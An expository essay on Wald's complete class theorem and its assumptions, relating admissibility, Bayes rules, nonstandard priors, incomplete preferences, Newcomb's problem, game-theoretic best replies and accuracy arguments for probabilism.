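*Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) contains a short proof that shows where compactness is needed. The finite proof found a hyperplane and used its weights as a prior. With infinitely many states, a rule's risks form a function of the state, and the hyperplane corresponds to a linear map that turns each such function into a number. If the functions are continuous and the state space is compact, then by the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem, any such map that is never negative on positive functions is an integral against a finite measure. Rescaling the measure gives a proper prior. This can fail when the state space is the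 whole real line. For example, the map that takes each risk function to its limit as $\theta$ goes to infinity is linear and never negative on positive functions, but it ignores the risk at every actual state, so no prior corresponds to it.

Duanmu and Roy later showed that if the state space is compact and risks are continuous, every admissible rule is Bayes, even without Wald's other conditions. Compactness and continuity are both needed. To show that continuity is, they use a coin whose chance of heads may be any positive number up to 1. The agent sees one toss and estimates that chance under squared error. Always answering 0 is admissible, but it is not Bayes, because a Bayes estimate here is an average of positive numbers and so is positive. They label the coins by the numbers from 0 to 1, with the label 0 standing for a coin that always lands heads. This makes the state space compact,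 but the risk jumps at 0.

Without compactness, *limits* of Bayes rules take the place of Bayes rules. Wald proved a result of this kind in 1949, Lucien Le Cam extended it in 1955, and Lawrence Brown gave a modern version in 1986. In Brown's version, the actions form a closed convex set in Euclidean space, and the densities are strictly positive. The loss is strictly convex in the action, grows without limit for extreme actions and satisfies a mild continuity condition. Every admissible rule is then the limit, for almost every observation, of Bayes rules for priors that each put weight on only finitely many states. Reporting the reading unchanged, for example, is the limit of the Bayes rules that multiply it by $K^2/(K^2+1)$ as $K$ grows. The theorem gives a necessary condition for admissibility but not a sufficient one, because the plain estimator for three quantities is also a limit of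 this kind and is inadmissible.

In 1963 Jerome Sacks proved that a single improper prior can replace the whole sequence in one-parameter models whose density is proportional to $e^{x\theta}$, a form that includes the normal distribution with known variance. These models belong to the *exponential families*, which also include the Poisson and binomial distributions. Brown and others extended the result to exponential families with several parameters. In James Berger and Cidambi Srinivasan's version, every admissible estimator is generalised Bayes if the loss is continuous, strictly convex in the estimate and unbounded for extreme estimates.

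A test is still needed to tell which generalised Bayes rules are admissible. In 1971 Brown found one for a broad class of estimators of the normal mean. He associated each estimator with a randomly moving particle, and proved that the estimator is admissible exactly when the particle is certain to keep returning to the region where it started. For the flat prior, the particle follows Brownian motion, which keeps returning in one or two dimensions but eventually leaves and never returns in three or more.

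### Priors with infinitesimals

All these theorems have conditions, which Duanmu and Roy note often exclude problems where the unknown is a whole probability distribution rather than a few numbers. Their own theorem requires only that risks be finite, but it changes both sides of the equivalence.

On one side, they weaken admissibility. A rule is *extended admissible* if no available rule beats it by at least some fixed margin $\varepsilon > 0$ in every state. Every admissible rule is extended admissible, and so are some inadmissible ones. The plain estimator is extended admissible however many quantities it estimates, because the James–Stein estimator's advantage over it shrinks towards zero as the true values grow, and no other rule has a fixed advantage everywhere.

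With finitely many states and finite risks, the extended admissible rules are exactly the Bayes rules, whether or not the prior has full support. For example, with the test that never fails a fine machine, "always run" is dominated but still extended admissible, because its risk if the machine is fine is already zero and can't be lowered.

Duanmu and Roy also enlarge the set of priors. They use *nonstandard analysis*, a branch of mathematics based on logic, which extends the real numbers to include positive *infinitesimals*, which are smaller than every positive real number, and their reciprocals, which are infinite. A nonstandard prior is a probability distribution whose probabilities may be infinitesimal but still add up to 1. A rule is *nonstandard Bayes* if, under some nonstandard prior, its average risk is within an infinitesimal of the lowest that any ordinary rule achieves. Duanmu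 and Roy proved that a rule is extended admissible if and only if it is nonstandard Bayes.

In the normal-mean problem, a single normal prior with an infinite standard deviation $K$ can replace the sequence of priors in Blyth's method. The formula from that method still holds, so the plain estimator's average risk for $p$ quantities exceeds the minimum by $p/(K^2+1)$, which is now infinitesimal.

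The proof reuses the finite argument. Nonstandard analysis provides a set that contains every ordinary state and, though infinite, follows the same basic rules as a finite set. As before, there is a separating hyperplane, but it now separates the achievable points from those that are lower than the rule's own point by a fixed margin in every coordinate. The hyperplane's weights give the nonstandard prior.

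A prior must spread its weight widely enough to establish ordinary admissibility. With continuous risks, a rule is admissible if its excess average risk is infinitely small compared with the prior probability of every open region around an ordinary state. For a single quantity, the excess risk is of order $1/K^2$ and the prior probability is of order $1/K$, so the test succeeds, which is Blyth's argument again. For two quantities, both are of the same order, and the test is inconclusive although the estimator is admissible. Duanmu and Roy leave open whether some refinement of nonstandard Bayes matches ordinary admissibility exactly.

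### Other standards of admissibility

The choice between admissibility and extended admissibility decides whether the plain estimator survives in three dimensions. *Bayes with No Shame* compares standards that differ much more, and in which the objects being judged may not be estimates or forecasts at all. Only for dominance in risk is the certificate of a good rule a prior. The paper sets three other standards beside it:

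- Some statistical tests keep a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis and allow the user to stop at any time. If the hypothesis is a single distribution, such a measure is admissible exactly when it behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game under that distribution.
- A method that outputs a set of possible answers must include the true one with, say, 90% probability. Among methods that do, shorter sets are better, and the certificate comes from the rank of the new case among earlier ones.
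- A forecaster who makes many predictions in a row may need only its average loss to approach the lowest possible in each state.

The paper proves that none of the four standards implies another. Much of this follows from the set-up, because the proof combines separate components into one system, and a good forecaster paired with a wasteful test passes one standard and fails another. The paper acknowledges that the result may seem true by definition.

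One of its examples does not depend on pairing. A forecaster is certain that a coin has a 0.3 chance of heads and forecasts 0.3 on every toss. Under log loss this is admissible, since any other forecast does worse if the chance is 0.3. If the chance is 0.7, the forecaster's average loss is about 0.95 per toss, when the lowest achievable is about 0.61, and more data does not reduce the difference. So a rule can be admissible and Bayes for a proper prior and still fail the long-run standard.

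In another example, dominance excludes a forecaster who seems to learn well by announcing the observed frequency of heads after $n$ tosses. If the chance of heads is 0.3, the first five tosses all land the same way about 17% of the time, and the forecast is then 0% or 100%. If the next toss lands the other way, the log loss is infinite, so the risk is infinite too. Adding half a head and half a tail to the counts before taking the frequency keeps the risk finite in every state where both sides can come up. This adjusted forecast is the Bayes rule for a particular proper prior.

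### What kind of prior is left

The argument from dominance to Bayesian rationality needs a prior that an agent could have. A flat prior over the real line doesn't assign a probability to $\theta$ lying between 0 and 1. It only implies that $\theta$ is half as likely to lie there as between 0 and 2. It can also lead to judgements that no proper prior allows. Whatever the true values are, the vector of readings is more likely than not to be longer than the vector of true values. But whatever the readings are, an agent with the flat prior who sees them thinks it more likely than not that the true vector is longer. If a proper prior led to both judgements, each event would have an overall probability above one half, which is impossible because the events exclude each other. In an earlier version of their paper, Duanmu and Roy (2016) describe failures of this type, called *nonconglomerability*,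 as a drawback of giving up proper priors.

A limit of Bayes rules is no easier to interpret. Each rule in the sequence is optimal for an agent with a different prior, and the limit may be optimal for none of them. A nonstandard prior is at least a single distribution that adds up to 1. But a normal prior with an infinite standard deviation gives only infinitesimal probability to $\theta$ lying within a trillion of zero, so an agent with this prior would bet at any finite odds that $|\theta|$ is larger than a trillion. After one reading, the same agent's opinions look sensible, because they are within an infinitesimal of a normal distribution centred on the reading. Such a prior is easier to see as a device for producing those later opinions than as a description of anyone's prior beliefs.

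A defender of the argument can reply that real quantities have limits. If the agent knows that $\theta$ lies between −1,000 and 1,000, the state space is compact and the risks are continuous, so every admissible rule is Bayes for a proper prior. Reporting the reading, the rule that needed a flat prior, is then inadmissible, because replacing any estimate outside the range with the nearest endpoint reduces the error in every state. A uniform prior over the range gives almost the same estimates for readings well inside it. I find no fault with this reply when the agent knows such limits.

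The complete class argument has less force when the unknown is a whole probability distribution. Bounding a few numbers doesn't make the space of possible distributions compact, and the only equivalence between being admissible and being Bayesian that holds without further conditions allows infinitesimal probabilities and uses a weaker notion of admissibility.

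## What does the theorem assume about an agent's preferences and choices?

Even with finitely many states, the theorem needs more than the principle that nobody should follow a dominated plan. Its set-up includes four further premises:

- Every action has a loss in every state, and that loss is a single real number.
- The agent judges a plan in a given state by its average loss there.
- The agent can choose between plans by lottery.
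- The agent's choice does not affect which state is the true one.

A critic of the argument for Bayesian rationality can reject any of these without disputing a line of the proof.

### A number for every outcome

The theorem scores outcomes with real numbers, and any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the theorem therefore assumes an agent whose preferences are *complete* and *transitive*. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z. The theorem doesn't apply to agents without such preferences, so it can't show that they will follow dominated plans.

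Completeness restricts an agent's preferences, even though any agent offered two options has to do something. It allows indifference but rules out another way of having no preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album may have no preference between them, even after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. It can't be represented by assigning one number to each option. The egg and the album would need the same number, and so would the egg with a dollar and the album. The egg would then be worth the same with or without the dollar, but the person prefers to have the dollar.

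*The Behavioral Implications of Statistical Decision Theory* (Furtado 2022) works out which conditions on preferences correspond to dominance in risk. One is completeness within each state. An agent that knew the machine was broken would have to be able to rank any two lotteries over actions. But it need not be able to rank "always run" against "always stop", which are each better in a different state. So the theorem addresses only hard comparisons between states, because it assumes the agent can already make every comparison within a state.

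A defender can try to extend the theorem to agents with gaps in their preferences. Such an agent has several utilities, such as one for money and one for sentiment, and prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good on every utility and better on at least one. The defender then plots each plan as a point with one coordinate for every pair of a state and a utility. The hyperplane proof works as before, so every undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of these coordinates.

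This doesn't make the agent's preferences complete. Suppose the egg scores 10 for money and 0 for sentiment, the egg with a dollar scores 11 and 0, and the album scores 0 and 10. The agent might choose the egg over the album on one occasion, and the album over the egg with a dollar on another. Neither choice is dominated. Let $w$ be the weight on money and $1-w$ the weight on sentiment. The first choice is best if $w$ is at least 0.5, and the second is best if $w$ is at most 10/21 (about 0.48), so no single value of $w$ fits both.

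The defender can answer that the two choices belong in one plan. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two offers the agent will get. A plan to take the egg from the first offer and the album from the second averages 5 for money and 5 for sentiment. A plan to take the album from the first and the egg with a dollar from the second averages 5.5 for money and 5 for sentiment, so it dominates the other plan. An agent that plans ahead and averages over the coin therefore has a reason not to make the original pair of choices, which no single weighting could explain.

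Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, use an exchange of this kind to argue that agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to close them. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John likes anchovy least and vetoes swapping mushroom for it, while David likes anchovy best and vetoes swapping it for pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. If each gives up his veto with a suitably chosen probability, they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization", though they present the argument as intuitive and leave a rigorous version to others.

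Thornley answers that an agent can keep its gaps and still avoid dominated plans. An agent with a gap might swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, which leaves it worse off than if it had done nothing. It can avoid this by refusing any option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Refusing never goes against its preferences, because it has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar.

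In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves that a more general rule of this type works, even when chance events intervene. The agent chooses among its currently acceptable plans, excluding any that another of them dominated at an earlier stage. With the coin and the two offers, it would discard the dominated plan and could then take the egg both times, the album both times, or the album first and the egg with a dollar second. An observer could find weights to fit whichever plan it chose, but the other two were also acceptable, and all three could have remained so if one of those two had come with a small bonus. Petersen distinguishes what an agent chooses from what its preferences require. He also proves that, for agents that don't foresee their later options, some gaps remain however many choices they face.

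Thornley's objection therefore succeeds as a point about preferences, because an agent can avoid dominated plans without having complete preferences. The objection makes less difference to behaviour if one plan covers all of the agent's choices. Gaps in the agent's preferences then affect which plan it picks at the start, but an agent with complete preferences could have picked the same plan.

### What Savage derives and Wald takes as given

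Savage's 1954 theorem starts with an agent's preferences and assumes no losses or likelihoods. In the summary given in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017), the agent has preferences over *acts*, which are functions from a set of states to a set of consequences. If these preferences satisfy certain postulates, they determine a probability distribution over the states and a utility for each consequence, and the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility.

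The agent's probabilities come from its preferences among bets. An agent that would rather win a prize if the machine is broken than win the same prize if it is fine treats "broken" as the more probable state. One postulate requires this preference to stay the same whatever the prize is. Such preferences rank events from less to more probable. Comparing these events with a finely divided set of events, such as the possible results of a long run of coin tosses, turns the ranking into numbers. The agent's preferences among gambles with those probabilities then determine its utilities.

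Savage's result is stronger than Wald's because a single probability distribution accounts for all of the agent's preferences, whereas Wald's theorem only matches each admissible rule with some prior. But Savage also assumes more. His first postulate is that preferences over all acts are complete and transitive. The owner of the wedding album violates it, and so does anyone who can't rank "always run" against "always stop". The acts must include ones that lead to the same consequence in every state, even if nobody could perform them. Gaifman and Liu add that the proofs need "additional problematic assumptions". Someone who rejects Wald's premises because they require completeness has the same reason to reject Savage's.

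Furtado shows what would have to be added to Wald's set-up to get a single prior. The agent needs complete preferences over all plans. If it prefers one plan to another, it must also prefer a lottery between the first plan and any third plan to a lottery between the second and that third plan with the same probabilities. Together with some continuity conditions, these requirements yield one prior for the whole ranking. Respect for dominance alone does not imply the mixing condition. Furtado also proves that preferences fix the utilities in each state only up to a change of scale, which may differ from state to state. Such a change does not affect which plans dominate others, but it changes the prior that makes a given rule a Bayes rule.

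*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) criticises the complete class theorem for assuming a utility function, and derives one from a condition on how an agent chooses its successor. A leader has to choose a successor, who will then face one of several scenarios. Sometimes a candidate is available who would produce the same results as the leader in each scenario. The leader is *reflectively stable* if, in every such case, the leader's choice gives each outcome the same chance as appointing that candidate would. The post proves that a leader whose choices depend only on the list of available lotteries is stable in all these problems exactly when it maximises expected utility, with further utilities to break ties. The argument takes the probability of each outcome as given, so it can't replace Wald's derivation of a prior.

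### Averages within each state

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that risk is an average, so the theorem is about not wasting expected utility, rather than utility itself. The definition of risk therefore already assumes part of what the theorem was supposed to show a sceptic about expected utility.

The machine example shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent judges a plan by its worst possible or median loss in each state. In each cell below, the first number applies if the machine is fine and the second if it is broken.

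| Rule | Average loss | Worst loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Always stop | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Follow the test | 0.2, 0.2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Go against the test | 0.8, 0.8 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Following the test can lead to an error in either state, so by the worst-loss standard "always run" dominates it. By the median standard, following the test dominates every other rule, because it is right 80% of the time in both states. The principle of avoiding dominated plans is the same in all three columns, but it excludes different plans. In this example, the remaining plans are all Bayes rules in Wald's sense, but his theorem guarantees this only for the average standard.

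The usual defence of averages relies on the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, then one can assign utilities to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The first two axioms are completeness and transitivity, and the third, continuity, excludes outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. The fourth is *independence*: an agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y when the outcome is otherwise Z in both cases. Furtado's list of conditions includes a form of independence within each state as an axiom. Wald's theorem can't support this axiom, because the theorem relies on it to define risk.

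The theorem still goes beyond the premise. The chances within a state are known, as the test's error rates are in the example, and Wald and Neyman were willing to average over those chances even though they distrusted priors. Someone who agrees with them can accept the premise and learn something new from the theorem, which moves from averaging over known chances to averaging over states whose chances nobody knows. The premise alone does not force this step. Furtado's basic model requires averaging within each state, but it allows agents who consider only the worst state as well as agents with a prior.

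Furtado identifies another condition implicit in the definition of risk, that the agent cares only about which actions a plan leads to in each state and with what probability. This excludes agents for whom gathering information is costly. In one of Furtado's examples, an agent prefers not to pay to tell apart two states in which it would act the same way. The condition rules out this preference because paying would not change the agent's actions. One can add the cost to the loss, but the loss then depends on the plan as well as on the state and the action.

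### Access to lotteries

In Demski's example, the safe action is worth (2, 2) in the two states, and the two gambles are worth (1, 10) and (10, 1). Neither gamble dominates the safe action, but a coin toss between them does, because it is worth (5.5, 5.5) on average. If the agent couldn't randomise, it could take the safe action without violating dominance, even though no Bayesian would take it.

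The same is true if the safe action is worth 5.4 in both states, so the agent need not give up much to get certainty. Game theory textbooks contain similar cases, in which a strategy is not the best reply to any belief about the opponent, yet no other single strategy dominates it. Cheng and Börgers (2023) prove in *Dominance and Optimality* that, under certain assumptions, every undominated option is the best choice in some situation. Their general theorem covers strategies in games, experiments and monetary lotteries. They stress that it holds only if domination by a mixture of options counts.

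An agent whose safe action is worth 5.4 can object that a coin toss would leave it with one of the gambles, and so with an even chance of getting 1 whichever state is true. The toss is better in each state only on average, so an agent that rejects averaging can reject the toss. An agent that judges plans by their worst result in each state scores the toss at (1, 1) and keeps the safe action, which no available plan dominates by that standard.

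The premise is a weak assumption for agents that accept averages, because they can use any observation that has the same distribution in every state as a coin. Suppose the last digit of a clock reading is equally likely to be odd or even in both states. Then the rule "take the first gamble if the digit is even and the second if it is odd" is deterministic and is worth (5.5, 5.5).

A Bayesian never needs to toss the coin. Under any prior, a lottery's average risk is the average of its rules' average risks, so at least one of those rules does as well as the lottery. An agent with no prior needs the coin to leave the safe action for a gain in expected utility in both states, because neither gamble dominates the safe action by itself. Moving directly to one of the gambles would mean a loss in one state and a gain in the other, and the principle of avoiding dominated plans gives the agent no reason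 to accept that.

### States that the choice does not affect

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Suppose the states are "box full" and "box empty". Taking both boxes then gives $1,001,000 if the box is full and $1,000 if it is empty, while taking only the closed box gives $1,000,000 or $0. Taking both boxes dominates, so it is the only admissible plan and the only Bayes rule for every prior.

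If the predictor is right 99% of the time about both kinds of agent, those who take both boxes average $11,000 and those who take only one average $990,000. Dominance does not reflect this difference because it compares the plans with the contents of the box held fixed, and the contents depend on what the predictor expects the agent to do. If a state instead describes how the predictor responds to each plan, the payoffs, again in thousands of dollars, are as follows.

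| Plan | Predicts correctly | Always fills the box | Never fills the box | Predicts wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1 | 1,001 | 1 | 1,001 |

Neither plan now dominates the other. If the agent rules out the last column, taking one box is a Bayes rule whenever the first column has a probability of at least one in a thousand.

People who would take both boxes reply that nothing the agent does now can change whether the money is already in the box, so they consider "full" and "empty" proper states. Their opponents think that states should not depend on the agent's plan, even through predictions of it. The theorem can't settle the dispute, because it applies to whichever states one chooses. One can always make the states independent of the plan by letting each state specify the result of every plan, but this usually leaves fewer plans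 dominated.

If the states are chosen badly, an option can also count as admissible even though another is certain to do better. Suppose a forecaster must give a probability for the sentence "The forecaster gives this sentence a probability below 1/2", with squared error as the loss. If the states are "true" and "false", every forecast is admissible, including 0.9. But the forecast determines whether the sentence is true. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 both make it false, with losses of 0.81 and 0.25 respectively, and 0.25 is the lowest loss possible. Commenters on *Complete Class* discussed whether the theorem makes sense for agents that reason about self-referential sentences like this one, and left the question open.

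The premise that an agent's plans don't affect the state of the world is harmless in ordinary statistical problems, since a machine doesn't break because someone plans to stop it. The premise becomes restrictive when the agent is uncertain about other agents or its own beliefs.

### Demski's attempt to assume less

Demski thought it strange for an argument in favour of probabilities to begin with likelihoods. In *Complete Class*, he removes them by treating the error in an observation as part of the state. The machine then has four states, each of which fixes the reading, so every likelihood is 0 or 1. This is a special case of the finite theorem, so it needs no new proof. The losses become:

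| Rule | Fine, reads "pass" | Fine, reads "fail" | Broken, reads "pass" | Broken, reads "fail" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always stop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the test | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Go against the test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The change does not limit what the theorem can express, as Demski notes, but it does reduce what the theorem excludes. With the original states, going against the test was the only deterministic rule that was dominated. It is now the only rule with no loss in either of the two middle columns, so no other rule or lottery dominates it. The information that the test is usually right now has to come from the prior instead of the likelihoods.

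He then replaces the numerical loss with a preference ordering in each state, and uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem within each state to derive the numbers from that ordering. Both theorems are proved, but the agent has to satisfy the four axioms, including completeness.

The remaining steps are only a sketch. In 2018 Demski wrote that a detailed version was in preparation. He proposes to derive independence from admissibility by including coin tosses in the states. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y. Given two plans that both yield Z on tails, however, it prefers the one that yields Y on heads to the one that yields X on heads. If we split the state into two, one for heads and one for tails, the plan with X is better in the heads state and equal in the tails state, so it dominates the plan that the agent prefers.

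A commenter asked whether this builds independence into the set-up. The derivation does assume that the agent's preference between X and Y when the coin lands heads is the same as it would be with no coin involved. People who violate independence may reject that assumption. Someone who values certainty, for instance, may prefer X to Y when X is guaranteed but not when the coin could have left them with neither, because what would have happened on tails affects how good X is for them on heads.

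Splitting the states also means that the coin toss no longer dominates the safe action. The plan that takes the first gamble on heads and the second on tails has utilities of 1 and 10 in the two parts of the first state, and 10 and 1 in the two parts of the second. The safe action gives 2 in all four parts, so it is better in two of them. Restoring the dominance requires a reason to average over heads and tails.

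Demski's sketch gets its numerical utilities at this stage from a theorem by Marcus Pivato about *separable* preferences, in which the comparison of two plans depends only on the cases where they differ. The coins are then meant to replace the probabilities in a lottery. This approach would also make the continuity axiom unnecessary, although some utilities might then be infinite. The person who values certainty rejects something close to separability, since the tails outcome matters to them even when it is the same in both plans.

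## Which later theorems use the same geometry?

The finite proof works on lists of numbers, whatever the numbers measure. Each number may be a loss in a possible state, a payoff against an opponent's move or the utility of a person. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *The comparative statics of dominance*, call all of these "cases". They trace the study of undominated options back to Vilfredo Pareto on social choice in 1906, Émile Borel on games in 1921 and Wald on statistics in 1939. The separation argument produces weights in all three fields, which are probabilities in some and shares of influence in others.

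### Beliefs about an opponent

A player in a game chooses without knowing what the opponent will do, so the opponent's possible moves take the place of states. A *best reply* to a belief about those moves is an action with the highest expected payoff under that belief. One action *strictly dominates* another if its payoff is higher against every move. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, proved that an action in a finite game is a best reply to some belief if and only if no other action, or lottery over actions, strictly dominates it.

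Battigalli (2025), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, jokes that Pearce discovered this "for the last time", as Columbus was the last to discover America. Wald's theorem was already in the statistical literature, which Pearce cited. Four of the actions in Battigalli's example have these payoffs (higher is better):

| Action | Opponent moves left | Opponent moves right |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 |
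| b | 1 | 4 |
| c | 2 | 2 |
| e | 4 | 0 |

Let $q$ be the player's probability that the opponent moves right. Switching from c to a gains $2-3q$ on average, and switching from c to b gains $3q-1$. The belief most favourable to c is $q = 1/2$, where either switch still gains 0.5. A fair coin toss between a and b also gains 0.5 on average over c, whichever way the opponent moves. These gains are equal by von Neumann's minimax theorem, which Battigalli uses in place of a separating hyperplane. In general, the gain from the best switch, under the belief most favourable to the original action, equals the largest average gain that a lottery can guarantee. No belief supports the action exactly when this gain is positive, which is also exactly when some lottery strictly dominates the action.

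Action e is a best reply only for a player who is certain of "left". Action a dominates it, but not strictly. For such cases in two-player games, *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) states Pearce's result that an action is undominated in Wald's sense exactly when it is a best reply to some full-support belief. This is again the full-support version of the finite theorem.

With two or more opponents, each case is a combination of moves, and the belief that supports an action may have to link moves that the opponents make independently. Suppose two strangers in separate rooms each choose tea or coffee, and a bettor may take one of four tickets. The first pays 8 if both choose tea, the second pays 8 if both choose coffee, the third pays 4 if their choices match, and the fourth always pays 3. Nothing dominates the matching ticket, and it is a best reply to the belief that the strangers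 are certain to match, with tea and coffee equally likely. But it is not a best reply to any belief that treats their choices as independent. If two teas are more likely than two coffees, the tea ticket is better, and if two coffees are more likely, the coffee ticket is better. If they are equally likely, independent choices match at most half the time, so the matching ticket is worth at most 2, which is less than the 3 that the fourth ticket always pays. The belief that makes an action a best reply may therefore be one that the player has good reason to reject.

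Pearce's lemma doesn't support Bayesianism more strongly than Wald's theorem does. Game theorists assume from the start that a rational player has a belief and maximises expected payoff, and the lemma means they don't have to check infinitely many beliefs. Games do offer a reason to hold some beliefs rather than others, because the opponent is choosing too. In a game that Apt describes, three or more players each pick a whole number from 1 to 100, and those closest to two thirds of the average share a prize. A lottery over lower numbers strictly dominates 100, so no rational player picks 100. Once everyone has ruled out 100, the same reasoning excludes 99, and after 99 rounds only 1 is left. This requires the players to know that the others are rational, to know that the others know this, and so on. Wald's problem offers no such reason to favour some beliefs, because no rational opponent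 chooses whether the machine is broken.

How many options are dominated also depends on the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose the payoffs in the table are dollars, and the player's utilities for 1, 2 and 4 dollars are 0, 2 and 3. Action c then has a utility of 2 against either move, while the coin toss averages 1.5, and nothing dominates c. Curello and colleagues proved that, in a finite problem, making the agent more risk-averse separately in each case never removes an option from the undominated set.

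### The accuracy of credences

The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti applied dominance to beliefs themselves, and the philosopher James Joyce made this the basis of an argument for *probabilism* in 1998. Probabilism is the view that a rational person's degrees of belief, or *credences*, obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. Count a true sentence as 1 and a false one as 0, and add up the squared errors. If it rains, the total is

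$$(1-0.6)^2 + (0-0.6)^2 = 0.52,$$

and it is the same if it stays dry. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total of 0.50 either way, so they dominate.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved a similar result in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. For every *incoherent* forecast, meaning one that fits no probability distribution, some coherent forecast has a lower penalty in every possible case. For any coherent forecast, no other forecast does at least as well in every case.

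With squared error, the penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and the truth. The forecast is the point (0.6, 0.6), and the two possible truths are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent forecasts form the segment between those truths, and the nearest is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to each truth by 0.02, the square of the distance moved. With more events, the coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the possible truths. These also form a convex set, and moving to its nearest point works the same way. For other penalties, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a *Bregman divergence*, a generalised distance that obeys a matching inequality.

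Part of this result already follows from Wald's theorem. If stating a forecast is the action and all penalties are finite, an undominated forecast minimises the expected penalty for some prior. Under squared error, as with Taylor's forecaster, the forecast that does this matches the prior's own probabilities, so it must be coherent. Predd and colleagues go further by finding a single forecast that is better in every state, whereas the better rule in Wald's theorem may be a lottery over forecasts and may be better in only one state.

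The argument depends on how one scores errors. A penalty is *strictly proper* if reporting one's actual probability always gives a lower expected penalty than reporting any other number. Squared error is strictly proper, but absolute error is not. Someone whose probability for an event is 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 from reporting 0.65. With absolute error, reporting 0.65 instead of 0.6 lowers the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

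| Credences in rain and no rain | Squared error if wet, if dry | Absolute error if wet, if dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52, 0.52 | 1, 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1, 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02, 1.62 | 0.2, 1.8 |

In the rain example, any forecast's absolute error if it rains and its absolute error if it doesn't add up to 2, so no forecast dominates any other. With three possibilities, an incoherent forecast can dominate a coherent one. If exactly one of three teams will win, giving each a credence of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3 whichever team wins, while giving each a credence of zero has a total of 1.

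A defender can answer that a measure of accuracy shouldn't reward people for misreporting their own probabilities. But the definition of a proper rule only requires that people whose credences are probabilities expect to do best by stating them. A sceptic about probabilism can ask why it doesn't require the same for people whose credences aren't probabilities.

Predd and colleagues also assume that the penalty varies continuously with the forecast. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, worked out how far this assumption can be relaxed and gave a strictly proper rule for which the theorem fails. Pruss scores accuracy, so higher is better. There are two possible outcomes, and the scores jump when the forecast passes even odds. A forecast of even odds scores about 1.71 in the first outcome and 0.71 in the second, while a forecast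 that leans very slightly towards the second outcome scores about 0.71 and 1.71. Every probability function scores at most about 0.71 in at least one outcome, so none dominates an incoherent forecast that is assigned a score of 1.2 in both. Tossing a coin to choose between the two forecasts above does dominate it, because this averages about 1.21 in each outcome. Without continuity, the accuracy argument may need to allow lotteries, as Wald's theorem does.

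The argument excludes the same forecasts as de Finetti's older argument about betting. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) shows this for a large class of strictly proper scoring rules, comparing finitely many forecasts at a time. Rival forecasts can beat an agent's by at least a fixed margin in every outcome exactly when using the agent's forecasts as fair prices for bets would expose the agent to a sure loss.

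The accuracy argument supports probabilism more directly than Wald's theorem does. Wald's theorem assigns an agent a prior based on its decision rule, whereas the accuracy argument concerns the agent's own credences. But the argument assumes that the agent has numerical credences, and it covers only one forecast at a time, so it doesn't show that the agent should update by Bayes's theorem or act on its credences. Every probability function also passes its test, so credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain are allowed in a desert as well as in a monsoon.

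### Weights on people

In *Complete Class*, Demski replaces the states with people. Each coordinate is one person's utility from a policy, and the hyperplane gives each person a weight. A Pareto optimal policy then maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The economist John Harsanyi derived a similar formula in 1955 by assuming that both the group's preferences and its members' preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. His weights apply to the group's whole ranking of policies, while the hyperplane's only have to fit one policy.

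*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch 2017) gives an example in which a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot maximizes the weighted sum by splitting the cake. Above 2/3 Alice gets all of it, and below 1/3 Bob does. The machine example had the same kind of thresholds at priors of 0.2 and 0.8, but Alice's weight measures how much her interests count, and the cake example involves no uncertainty. Demski calls the parallel "an amusing mathematical pun". Giving everything to Alice is also Pareto optimal, so a demand for fair weights needs some justification other than Pareto optimality.

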